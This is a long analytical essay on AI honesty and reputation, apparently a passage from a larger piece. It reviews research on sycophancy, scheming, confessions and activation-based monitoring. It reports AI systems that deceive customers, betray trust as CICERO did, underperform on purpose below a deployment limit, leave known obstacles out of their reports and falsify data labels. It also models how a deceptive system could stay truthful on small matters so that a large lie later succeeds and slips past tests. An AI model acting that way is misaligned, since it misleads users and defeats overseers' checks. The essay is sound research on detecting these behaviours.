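Morris's argument applies to a chatbot only if its users treat agreement as a sign of flattery, and many apparently don't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophancy increased people's trust in AI and their reliance on it. Flattering such users now would help a chatbot be believed later. The incentive to contradict people arises only when they are alert to sycophancy, as some of the raters who score a model's answers may be.

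Suspicion does reduce a chatbot's influence, though. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans. Each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial, and discussed it with ChatGPT, which was told to change their mind while remaining truthful. Participants who saw no warning moved an average of 1.20 points toward the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party moved 0.86 points, 28 percent less. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

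A well-meaning chatbot could therefore gain by looking unbiased. The suspicion in this experiment concerned political bias rather than flattery. The warned participants also argued back more, which Morris's calmly calculating listener would not do.

### A language model with a reputation at stake

It is less clear whether a chatbot would act on this incentive. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, had a language model play a game in which it earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it. Before each task, the researchers told the model its true chance of success, and it reported either high or low confidence. An overconfident report could win the fee now, but if the model then failed, the damage to its reputation could lose it later work.

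The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Its behavior changed with the weight the game put on future fees. The theory predicts this change when the model's reputation is fragile but not when it is secure, and the model responded the same way in both cases. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model underestimated how safe its reputation was.

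This suggests that a model can take its reputation into account when the task gives it a reason to, though not very accurately. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) similarly warns that language models respond to the wording of prompts and don't reliably choose the best strategy, contrary to what reputation theory assumes. The model in the confidence game also stood to earn fees, so it was closer to Morris's flatterer than to his well-meaning adviser. Its behavior is weak evidence that a chatbot would contradict a correct user just to be more useful later.

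### Training can produce the same distortion without a motive

A chatbot could disagree too often without caring about its reputation. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) draws a similar distinction for sycophancy, which it describes as deliberate in people but a result of training data and objectives in AI systems. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how raters who like agreement can teach a reward model to favor it. Raters wary of flattery could cause the opposite problem by giving extra credit to replies that look independent.

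In an invented example, a correct verdict earns 1 point, and saying "you are wrong" earns a bonus of *b* whether or not it is correct. If the user has a probability *p* of being right, "you are right" earns *p* on average and "you are wrong" earns 1 − *p* + *b*. The system scores better by disagreeing whenever

*p* < (1 + *b*) / 2

With a bonus of 0.2, the AI contradicts users who are up to 60 percent likely to be right, and with a bonus above 0.6, it contradicts even users it estimates are 80 percent likely to be right. It doesn't need to remember the user or expect another conversation to do this.

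The two causes would produce different patterns. Morris's adviser has less reason to lie when the current decision is important, and none when it is the last. A habit learned from the bonus would persist in both cases, unless the reward depended on the stakes. Morris's listener also learns to discount disagreement as it becomes common, whereas a reward model keeps giving the same bonus until developers retrain it.

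Researchers could tell a chatbot that a user will never return, or that a decision is especially important, and see whether it contradicts correct users less often. Shapira and colleagues' private-grader test hardly changed how often models agreed with users, which suggests that sycophancy is a habit. Excessive disagreement may well be one too, but they didn't test it.

In training, balanced examples like those in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* serve the same purpose as Morris's payment for accuracy, but developers can construct them only for questions whose answers they know.

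## Deceptive systems that are truthful on small matters

Concern for reputation can lead a well-meaning adviser to say something false and a deceptive adviser to say something true. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modeled a listener who doesn't know an adviser's motives and can judge them only by what the adviser does. Advisers become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and they sometimes benefit from exploiting that credibility. In Sobel's model, as Crawford (2019) summarizes it in *Deceived while Rational*, a friend always tells the truth, while an enemy tells the truth until a sufficiently important chance to lie comes along.

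### When it pays to wait

Suppose the insurance chatbot could earn its operator $20 today by lying about whether a policy covers cracked phone screens. There is a 60 percent chance that the customer would find out. There is also a 50 percent chance that the same customer will later ask about home insurance, where a lie about flood damage could bring in $900. That lie would work on 40 percent of customers who trust the chatbot but only 5 percent of those who have caught it lying. The chatbot does better to tell the truth today if

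gain from lying now < chance of exposure × value of later trust

The value of later trust is 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.05) × $900, or $157.50, and a lie today has a 60 percent chance of destroying it. The expected loss is $94.50, far more than the $20 gain, so the chatbot tells the truth about phone screens. In Sobel's model, the listener always learns whether a report was true, so the chance of exposure is 1 and an enemy waits to lie whenever the gain from lying now is less than the value of later trust.

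So the chatbot's honesty about phone screens serves the same aim as its lie about floods. If the customer were about to close the account, the chatbot would have no reason to keep their trust and would lie for the $20, as Morris's biased adviser does on the last claim.

### Lies that pass for mistakes

If every lie is discovered, an enemy must choose carefully when to lie. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information, such as company insiders and financial gurus. Even their honest announcements are sometimes wrong, so the public struggles to distinguish lies from mistakes. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that he is dishonest.

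In a hypothetical example, an adviser's information is right 80 percent of the time. An honest adviser passes it on. An opportunist reverses it on one matter in ten, so his statements are right 74 percent of the time. If a listener initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the adviser is honest, a wrong statement lowers that only to 43 percent. If the adviser's information were perfect, a wrong statement would lower it to zero. Even a listener who knew these rates and checked every statement would typically need nearly 500 statements to become 99.4 percent sure that the adviser was an opportunist. An opportunist can make detection even harder by telling the truth whenever his reputation is low and lying once it has recovered.

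*Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013) examines a similar choice in war and finance, such as when an army hides where it will invade. If the other side sees only unclear signs of the preparations, the informed side is tempted to use up its advantage gradually.

Chatbots often make honest mistakes, so a deceptive one may not need to limit itself to a single large lie. Telling small truths before a large lie makes most sense where mistakes are rare and people can easily check claims. Bénabou and Laroque conclude that when truthfulness is hard to verify, it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders. A comparable rule would bar a chatbot that earns commission on insurance from advising people which policy to buy.

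### Ten true statements

Suppose a user initially gives a chatbot an even chance of being honest, then checks ten of its statements about small matters and finds them all true. The user assumes that honest systems are always right about such things and that deceptive ones lie about them 40 percent of the time. A deceptive system would produce ten true statements with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 165, and the user becomes 99.4 percent sure that the chatbot is honest.

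But if deceptive systems never lie on small matters, they produce ten true statements every time, just as honest ones do. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the right figure is still 50 percent. The user has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a false assumption, and checking more small statements won't reveal the error.

A more cautious user might be 90 percent confident in the assumption and allow a 10 percent chance that deceptive systems never lie on small matters.

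| True statements checked | Assumes deceivers lie on 40% of small matters | Allows a 10% chance that they never do | Knows that they never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 61.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 85.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 90.9% | 50% |

The cautious user's confidence never rises above 91 percent, however many small statements prove true. This limit matters when the stakes are high. Suppose the chatbot recommends moving a pension. The user would gain $5,000 if the chatbot is honest and lose $100,000 if it is deceptive, so following the advice is worthwhile only if the probability of honesty exceeds about 95 percent. The trusting user would follow it after ten true statements, but the cautious user would still refuse after a thousand.

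A false statement on a small matter would show a well-informed listener that the system wasn't honest. A deceptive system facing such a listener therefore has a reason to be truthful on small matters, because this keeps the trust it started with even though it earns no more.

### Why a contradiction seems to prove more

Suppose a user thinks deceptive chatbots are flatterers that correct only 30 percent of people's small factual errors, while honest ones correct 90 percent. Each justified correction is then three times as likely to come from an honest system as from a deceptive one, and five of them raise the probability of honesty from 50 to 99.6 percent. Agreement doesn't raise it, and in Morris's model agreement lowers an adviser's reputation. On these assumptions, a system trying to gain trust has an incentive to look for trivial mistakes to correct.

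Contradicting a user is strong evidence of honesty only if a deceptive system would have avoided it. A deceptive insurance chatbot would lose nothing by correcting a customer about a railway station's date or by hedging on railway history, so neither is evidence of honesty.

The chatbot's candor would be more informative if it told a customer who was about to buy a policy that floods weren't covered, because that would cost the operator a sale. But even candor that loses money is limited evidence. A deceptive chatbot would give up $20 on phone screens to protect $94.50 of later business, so its candor about the screens rules out only deceptive systems with less than $20 to gain from later trust. Users also seldom know what a deceptive system would be trying to achieve, so they can't easily tell when contradicting them worked against its aims.

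### The worry about AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and dangerously once it is strong. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "strategic betrayal" for the version in which the AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. It pretends because developers who discovered its real aims would probably shut it down or modify it.

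*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the idea with *King Lear*, in which the two older daughters declare boundless love for their father as he divides his kingdom. Flattery worked because Lear rewarded it. If he had distrusted flattery and rewarded frankness, the same daughters would have had a reason to point out his minor faults. Developers who reward candor, and users who admire it, may give a deceptive AI a similar reason to contradict people about things that don't matter to it.

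A system that is truthful on small matters in order to deceive on large ones would need an aim that it conceals from the user. It would also have to distinguish small matters from large ones, gain from trust that carries over from the small to the large, and deal with people who extrapolate from its record. Each of these conditions is open to doubt.

Sobel's adviser is a friend or an enemy throughout, while a language model's honesty may depend on the situation. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five AI agents play six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then made a move. In groups made up entirely of Llama-4-Maverick agents, they broke their announcements 98.6 percent of the time in one game and 10.2 percent in another. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate ranged from zero to 61.9 percent. These models don't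 look like fixed friends or enemies. But a model whose honesty varies with the situation could be truthful about railway dates and lie about insurance without any long-term plan, so this variation doesn't justify extrapolating from small matters to large ones.

An operator can also supply the aim. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which models act as customer-service agents. The researchers first check that the model knows what the customer is owed, such as a refund to the original card, then give it a private business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie. Some of the 18 models rarely made false statements, while others did so in several of the eight areas tested, which ranged from airline refunds to debt collection. So a line in the operator's instructions can be enough to give some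 models an aim that conflicts with the user's, even if no such aim arose in training.

A deceptive system that lies only about large matters may struggle to tell them from small ones. A question about flood cover, for example, may come from someone about to buy a policy or from a student writing an essay. Suppose such a system mistakes 5 percent of small matters for large ones and lies about them. Ten true statements on small matters should then raise the probability that a system is honest from 50 to 63 percent, and a hundred should raise it to 99.4 percent. A long record would justify the confidence that our trusting user reached after ten statements. The deceptive system can reduce this risk by lying only when it is sure the stakes are high, though it will then miss some opportunities to deceive. It would also slip less often if it could recognize tests.

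Many chatbots begin each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, but a deceptive chatbot can still build trust across conversations because the user remembers them. It only needs a fixed habit of telling the truth unless the stakes are high.

The customer need not be the same person each time, either. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) model a firm that deals with a long series of customers, each of whom buys once and sees the firm's current promise and whether it has kept its word in the past. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently patient firm, even an opportunistic one, can do about as well as if it could commit to its best plan. This supports the idea that a shared record can replace personal memory. However, the model concerns promises about what the firm will do, and Fudenberg and colleagues note that a reputation for reporting facts truthfully doesn't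 guarantee the same benefit.

Many copies of a chatbot also share one reputation, which changes the incentive to wait. Suppose a lie gains 1 unit in one conversation, but the copies would lose 1,000 units in total if it were exposed. If each copy cares only about its own conversation, it bears almost none of that loss and has little reason to hold back. If all the copies serve the same aim, they do better to tell the truth whenever the chance of exposure is above one in a thousand. The worry therefore requires an aim that extends across conversations, which is a stronger assumption than a willingness to lie in one of them.

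Ordinary training may not produce a system that aims to build trust and betray it later. If the reward depends only on what happens within a conversation, the system earns nothing in training for trust it could exploit only in a later one. Yet a system could learn to lie only on large matters without planning to betray anyone. This could happen if developers check its answers on small matters while another reward, such as one for sales, favors lies on large ones.

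One discovered lie could lead developers to retrain or withdraw a system, and the news would reach users of every copy. There is some evidence that AI systems lose trust when they lie. In the simulations described in *LH-Deception* (2025), one model performed a series of 14 tasks while another supervised it and kept a trust score between −1 and 1. Models that deceived more were trusted less. DeepSeek V3-0324 deceived at a rate of about 0.8, and its trust score was below −0.75.

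This shows the penalty for lying often, but the worry is about systems that lie rarely. The threat of exposure deters only a system that will still need trust afterward. It should restrain an insurance chatbot whose goal is to keep selling policies, but not a system that needs only one successful lie. If many copies of a system meet the conditions for lying on the same day, they can all lie before anyone discovers the first case.

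Small truths can win over listeners who don't understand the strategy, and people are often less suspicious than the theory assumes. Crawford describes an experiment by Joseph Tao-yi Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver. The receiver did best by choosing the true number, while the sender wanted a higher choice. When the sender wanted the choice to be two higher than the truth, the theory predicted that messages would carry no information and that receivers would ignore them and always choose 3. Senders did exaggerate, but their messages still rose with the true number, and receivers believed them more than they should have.

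AI listeners may have a similar weakness. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach et al., 2025), two copies of the same model chatted for three turns before one tried to persuade the other. Across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, the friendly exchange made the listener easier to persuade, even when the arguments were the same. The listener's own reports of trust were a poor guide to this effect. The trust came from friendliness rather than accuracy, but it carried over to an unrelated matter.

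### Starting small

One defense is to give a new adviser little responsibility and increase it gradually. Economists call this *starting small*, and Joel Watson analyzed it in the late 1990s. It can expose an enemy while little is at stake, but only if the enemy prefers a small betrayal now to a larger one later.

Fully trusting a system after a trial with tiny stakes fails, because a deceptive system can behave well during the trial. The stakes have to rise slowly enough that waiting isn't worthwhile. Suppose a deceptive system gains from a lie in proportion to the stakes, but the user always discovers the lie and stops using the system. Suppose also that at each step there is a 10 percent chance that the developer replaces the system before the next one. If the system loses nothing by telling the truth, it will wait whenever the next step's stakes, multiplied by 0.9, exceed the current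 ones. To make it lie at once, the user can't raise the stakes by more than about 11 percent per step.

If telling the truth costs the system a fraction *c* of what a lie would have gained, the general condition for an immediate lie is

next stakes / current stakes < (1 + *c*) / 0.9

A reward for candor makes *c* smaller, and can make it negative.

| What truthfulness does for the deceptive system at each step | Largest safe increase per step | Steps needed to go from 1% to full stakes |
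|---|---|---|
| Costs half of what a lie would gain | 67% | 10 |
| Costs nothing | 11% | 44 |
| Earns a reward worth 5% of what a lie would gain | 6% | 86 |

When truthfulness puts a deceptive system at a disadvantage, the system loses something with every step it waits to deceive, and a fairly short trial exposes it. Rewarding candor removes that disadvantage, so exposing the same system takes a much longer trial. The user also loses out, because an honest system does less useful work than it could throughout the trial.

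The method also requires the user to keep to the schedule, although a long run of good behavior makes it tempting to speed up. The user has to discover a lie before the next step, which is unlikely if the system makes many honest mistakes. And the method doesn't work for decisions that can't be divided into small ones, such as whether to have an operation.

Starting a system on small matters is still useful when the stakes can't rise much further. A deceptive system that waits for its largest opportunity does no harm until then, so a user who permanently limits what the system can decide also limits what it can gain by lying.

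### Advisers that added their own bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models exploit vagueness when their interests differ from a listener's. It uses a game that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends the listener a message about it. The listener wants to choose that number, while the adviser wants the listener to choose a slightly higher one. The difference is the adviser's *bias*.

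In theory, a biased adviser can't be believed when it gives exact numbers, because it would always inflate them. It can still credibly say which of several ranges the number is in. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative arrangement has two ranges, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. With a bias of 0.01, it has seven.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without hints, the models typically reported the true number plus their bias instead of giving a range, so an adviser with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.40 would report 0.52. A listener who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the true number. On a scale where 1 means the message fully reveals the number, the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 across the four positive biases, while the theory allowed only 0.18 to 0.53. Telling the models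 to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

Some of the models could work out, or at least reproduce, the vaguer strategy. When the researchers told them how many ranges to use, the four models built for step-by-step reasoning stated a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of messages, while the other four almost never did.

But vagueness wouldn't have helped the models in this experiment. The listener was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, so it learned to correct for a constant exaggeration. By the paper's formulas, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.014 if it reveals the number with a constant exaggeration and 0.050 if it uses the two ranges. Following the hint increased the models' losses in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness would help them.

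An adviser that reports 0.52 for 0.40 is also only loosely truthful. If the listener took the number literally, the adviser's best strategy would be to add exactly its bias, because the listener would then choose what the adviser wanted. Crawford gives the same rule for a sender who expects to be believed. The exaggeration was harmless here because the program corrected for it, but the people in Wang and colleagues' experiment corrected too little.

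The game also had only one round, so the models could not build a reputation. Their behavior is therefore no evidence for or against the idea that a system would tell the truth on small matters to make a large lie more believable later.

### No documented case so far

A limited search of research papers found no documented case of a language model that built trust by being truthful on small matters and then used that trust to lie on a large one. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because a system that was still waiting to lie would look like an honest one.

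The closest case is CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and try to conquer Europe. Meta intended it to be largely honest. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that CICERO planned a fake alliance with a human player so that the player would leave territory undefended, and then attacked. But CICERO gained the player's trust by promising an alliance, not through a record of accurate statements, and it was trained in a game where betrayal can help a player win.

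Language models can also gain a victim's trust for a scam when someone instructs them to. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studies romance scams, in which a swindler befriends the victim before asking for money. Participants trusted an AI partner more than a human operator following the same instructions. They described the AI as caring and a good listener, so its advantage came from rapport.

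Shi and colleagues' games provide a more direct test, because the same agents met for ten rounds and rated one another's trustworthiness after each. An agent building trust to exploit it later would keep its word early and break it later. Deception increased over time in only one of the 18 combinations of model and game in which all five agents used the same model. In a game where one player had to accept a loss for everyone's benefit, GPT-5.2 agents broke 10 percent of their announcements in the first round and 33 to 38 percent by the fifth. Even this doesn't look planned, because the agents had predicted only 4.5 percent of the broken announcements in that game in their private notes.

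Most of the other combinations stayed deceptive or became more honest. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 agents sharing a restaurant bill broke all of their announcements in the first round and 6 percent in the second. But every round had the same payoffs, so the agents never had a large opportunity worth waiting for.

KnownLieBench could be adapted to test for this kind of deception. Its simulated customer remembers earlier cases in a series of 14 and checks fewer claims as its trust grows. Researchers could let the model remember earlier cases too, and make the last case worth far more to the company than the others. They could then see whether the model lies more often in that case than when the same case comes first.

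## Whether rewarded candor extends to unrewarded matters

Developers can reward candor only where they can check it, so evidence that it extends further has to come from matters that the training didn't reward. For example, a perfect score for candor about railway dates doesn't show whether an insurance chatbot will also be candid about floods.

### From admitting mistakes to admitting aims

Some experiments suggest that candor spreads. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes two from 2025. Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the honesty carried over to admitting hidden aims in adversarial tests. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that training models to be more honest in ordinary chat can improve their reports about themselves.

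Li's result is more striking because a hidden aim matters far more than a wrong answer to a simple question. Learning only to apologize for factual errors would not explain why the model disclosed a hidden aim. But the model may have learned something narrower than honesty, such as admitting wrongdoing when the subject is its own conduct. The insurance chatbot could do that and still mislead a customer who asks only about floods.

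### Rewarding a separate confession

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a second output, the confession, whenever a system message asked for one. The confession lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

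In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even where the count was wrong, which could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike those in its training, designed to get it to cheat, invent facts, disobey instructions or scheme. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of misbehavior that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9 percent if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44 percent if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

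Honesty in confessions therefore extended to new kinds of misbehavior, but it didn't reliably extend to the main answer. OpenAI reports that models confessed to things they had hidden in the main answer, as with the letter. This can happen because the reward for confessing isn't applied to the main answer. A model can be deceptive and candid in the same exchange, depending on which output is rewarded for honesty, and a user who sees only the main answer doesn't benefit from the confession.

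### When confessing is easier than lying again

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect models to confess honestly, even though a model that can fool the judge of its main answer might also fool the judge of its confession. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 percent chance of getting away with cheating. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. Denying it in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying.

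OpenAI tested this by training a model's main answers and its confessions against the same weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, as it did with the false word counts. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, until it confessed nearly every time it had broken the instructions.

This reasoning depends on the misbehavior being easy to demonstrate. Suppose the insurance chatbot has made a policy sound slightly better than it is. The judge can't find clear evidence either way, so it accepts "I followed all my instructions" 95 percent of the time and a confession of slanting only 80 percent of the time. Confession training would then reward the chatbot more for denying the kind of misbehavior that people are least able to detect themselves.

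Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehavior and count it as a failure, and less likely to write that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

One test seemed to show the opposite. It gave the model a reason to do badly, because developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 percent. After training, fewer confessions fully acknowledged doing so on purpose. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. They matter a good deal for judging honesty, since the reason distinguishes deliberate failure from an ordinary mistake.

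The judge of a confession needs no answer key, so OpenAI could add confessions to all of its reinforcement learning tasks. A model would then have less chance to learn that confessing is rewarded only in settings that look like safety tests. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still answer honestly about everything it is asked and leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

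### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 left out

Ordinary reports are a harder test of a model's candor because the model has to volunteer the information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two such tests. One uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claiming to have checked something the model never checked. The other sets a task that would normally require a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the final message mentions this. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often.

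The improvement did not last. OpenAI decided not to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was less reliable in explaining what it had done during a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In November 2026 the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). They omitted obstacles, such as a missing file, more often in two tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

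An omission of this kind can mislead even when every sentence is true. Suppose a user asks for a company's total spending for the year, and the file for March is missing. A model could add up the other eleven months correctly and present the total without mentioning March. The user would see no odd wording or questionable claim that might prompt them to check.

The results are evidence against the idea that training raises or lowers candor as a single trait. These models scored about the same on most tests and improved on workplace conduct, but got worse at reporting obstacles. The test scores don't show why, and the cause need not be a wish to conceal anything. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to write professional documents with less filler, and a reward for brevity might teach a model to cut awkward details along with the padding. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,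 substantially reduced the omissions, so the models could evidently report many of these obstacles but did so less often without a reminder.

### Candor that depends on who is judging

A small experiment shows how training can make a model's candor depend on the judge it expects. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tell users whether they had solved a one-digit addition problem correctly. Each prompt described how suggestible an imaginary judge was. Telling a user that a wrong answer was wrong earned the model 1 point. Calling it correct earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the judge's suggestibility, so with the most suggestible judges a false "correct" earned more than the truth.

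After training the model, the researchers described to it a judge who couldn't be swayed at all, stricter than any it had encountered. Its rate of false agreement averaged 21.6 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained on the same rewards without such descriptions. Six of the nine training runs worked well, but the other three left the model sycophantic.

Harris and colleagues present this as a way to get good behavior from flawed feedback, and the candor did extend beyond the training conditions. But false agreement rose again when the description implied a more lenient judge, so the model had learned to be as truthful as the judge required. A deceptive system that is candid only where it expects a check behaves the same way. The experiment shows that training can produce this dependence when prompts describe the judge. Ordinary training seldom describes its judges so clearly,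 though a model might infer who is judging from other clues.

### What a model represents and what it says

Researchers can also examine a model's internals to check whether its statements match its own estimate of the truth. In April 2026, Manay Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* did this for sycophancy in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey recorded each model's activations on trivia prompts in which a user suggested either a wrong answer or the right one. The average difference between the two gave a direction associated with the user's error. He did the same with unrelated true and false statements, presented without a user's suggestion. Then he ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output changed in each comparison. Between 40 and 87 percent of the top heads were the same in both rankings, compared with about one head expected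 by chance.

Pandey also switched off the shared heads. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent but barely changed accuracy at judging plain statements, which went from 69 to 70 percent. The shared heads therefore reduced the model's agreement with mistaken users but were not necessary for judging facts. Pandey concludes that these models register the user's error and agree anyway.

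Training against sycophancy changed the models' replies far more than it changed this internal signal. Pandey trained two models on 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. He also compared two releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama that share pretraining but differ in post-training.

| Model | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained against sycophancy | 28% | 2% | AUROC changed by less than 0.026 |
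| Gemma-2-2B, trained against sycophancy | 52% | 28% | AUROC changed by less than 0.026 |
| Llama 70B, version 3.1 to 3.3 | 39% | 3.5% | Shared heads among the top 72 went from 57 to 51 |

The AUROC here belongs to a classifier that learned to recognize a user's error from the activations and then had to recognize false statements in general. It worked about as well after the training as before. (Gemma's two starting rates, 28 and 52 percent, come from separate experiments.)

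A comparison like this can rule out ignorance as a general explanation. If a model's activations distinguish true claims from false ones while it agrees with the false ones, the model had information that it didn't use in its answers. The evidence is weaker for any single reply, because the classifier's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85 on three models and 0.61 on the smallest. Pandey estimates that a working monitor would need about 0.9 with few false alarms.

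The comparison can't establish intent, and Pandey uses "lying" only to mean a measurable difference in activations. A habit of agreeing, learned because raters approved of it, could override the signal without any intent. The method also doesn't extend to matters of opinion, which include much of the advice people seek. When a question had no right answer, agreement involved many of the same heads, but the activations differed along an unrelated direction.

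It is also unclear what the signal's survival implies about training, because the signal should survive whether training produced honesty or a display of it. Even an honest model has to detect a user's error to correct it. Pandey describes the newer Llama's training as masking the machinery of sycophancy without removing it. When he removed the sycophancy direction from the activations, sycophancy rose by 10.5 points in the older Llama and 27 in the newer one. He takes this as a sign of possible fragility, but it could equally mean that the newer model relies more on the signal to avoid agreeing with mistaken users, as one would hope.

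### A test with four cells

A behavioral test can help answer the same question without access to a model's activations. Like any test of disagreement, it needs both users who are right and users who are wrong. It also needs both low stakes and high stakes, meaning cases where a lie would greatly advance whatever aim the system might have, to catch a system that lies only when the stakes are high. The tester counts how often the system contradicts the user in each of the four combinations.

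| Invented rates of contradiction | Low stakes, user wrong | Low stakes, user right | High stakes, user wrong | High stakes, user right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest system | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Contrarian system | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| System that saves its lies | 80% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

In the high-stakes cells for the insurance chatbot, the mistaken customer believes that a policy covers floods, and the correct one believes that it doesn't. A chatbot that lies only when the stakes are high agrees with the mistaken customer and contradicts the correct one, because both replies help to sell the policy. When the stakes are low, it behaves exactly like the honest system. The contrarian can be recognized because it contradicts correct users whether the stakes are high or low.

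The users' mistakes have to be ones that would serve a deceptive system's goal if left uncorrected. If a customer wrongly believed that a policy excluded floods, a deceptive chatbot would correct the error, as an honest one would, because the correction would help sell the policy. The tester must therefore guess what goal the system might have, and a test built around insurance sales would miss a chatbot whose operator wanted to discredit a rival bank.

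High-stakes questions may be harder than low-stakes ones, so the tester can ask about the same fact in two conversations, one with a student writing an essay and one with a customer about to buy. An honest system might still take more care with the customer, so a difference between the answers is a warning sign only if it favors the system's suspected aim.

Detecting rare lies would require a large test. Suppose a system tells mistaken users the truth 80 percent of the time when the stakes are low, and lies just often enough at high stakes to lower that to 76 percent. With 100 questions in each condition, chance alone often produces a gap that big. The tester would need about 800 questions per condition for a four-point gap to be two standard errors from zero.

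Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, where the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. It is encouraging that explaining the harm made Astra more truthful. But the prompt didn't offer Astra more to gain from lying, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to a larger temptation.

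Models that can recognize a test weaken all evidence of this kind, because their behavior in a test may not match their behavior elsewhere.

### Keeping some measures out of training

A developer who disliked the result of the four-cell test would be tempted to train the chatbot on the test. Suppose the developer rewards the insurance chatbot for truthful answers to a thousand questions about floods. The chatbot might become honest about insurance in general, or it might become truthful about floods and keep lying about theft. It would pass the flood questions either way, so the developer could no longer use them to tell which had happened.

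A measure of honesty can become less informative when developers use it to choose between models, even if they never train on it. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behavior, because this favors dishonest systems along with well-behaved ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 versions of a model, 60 behave well, 30 misbehave and confess, and 10 misbehave and deny it. A developer who discards every version that confesses keeps 70, including the 10 that deny. The share that misbehaves falls from 40 to 14 percent, but confessions, which had exposed three-quarters of the misbehaving versions, now expose none of those that remain.

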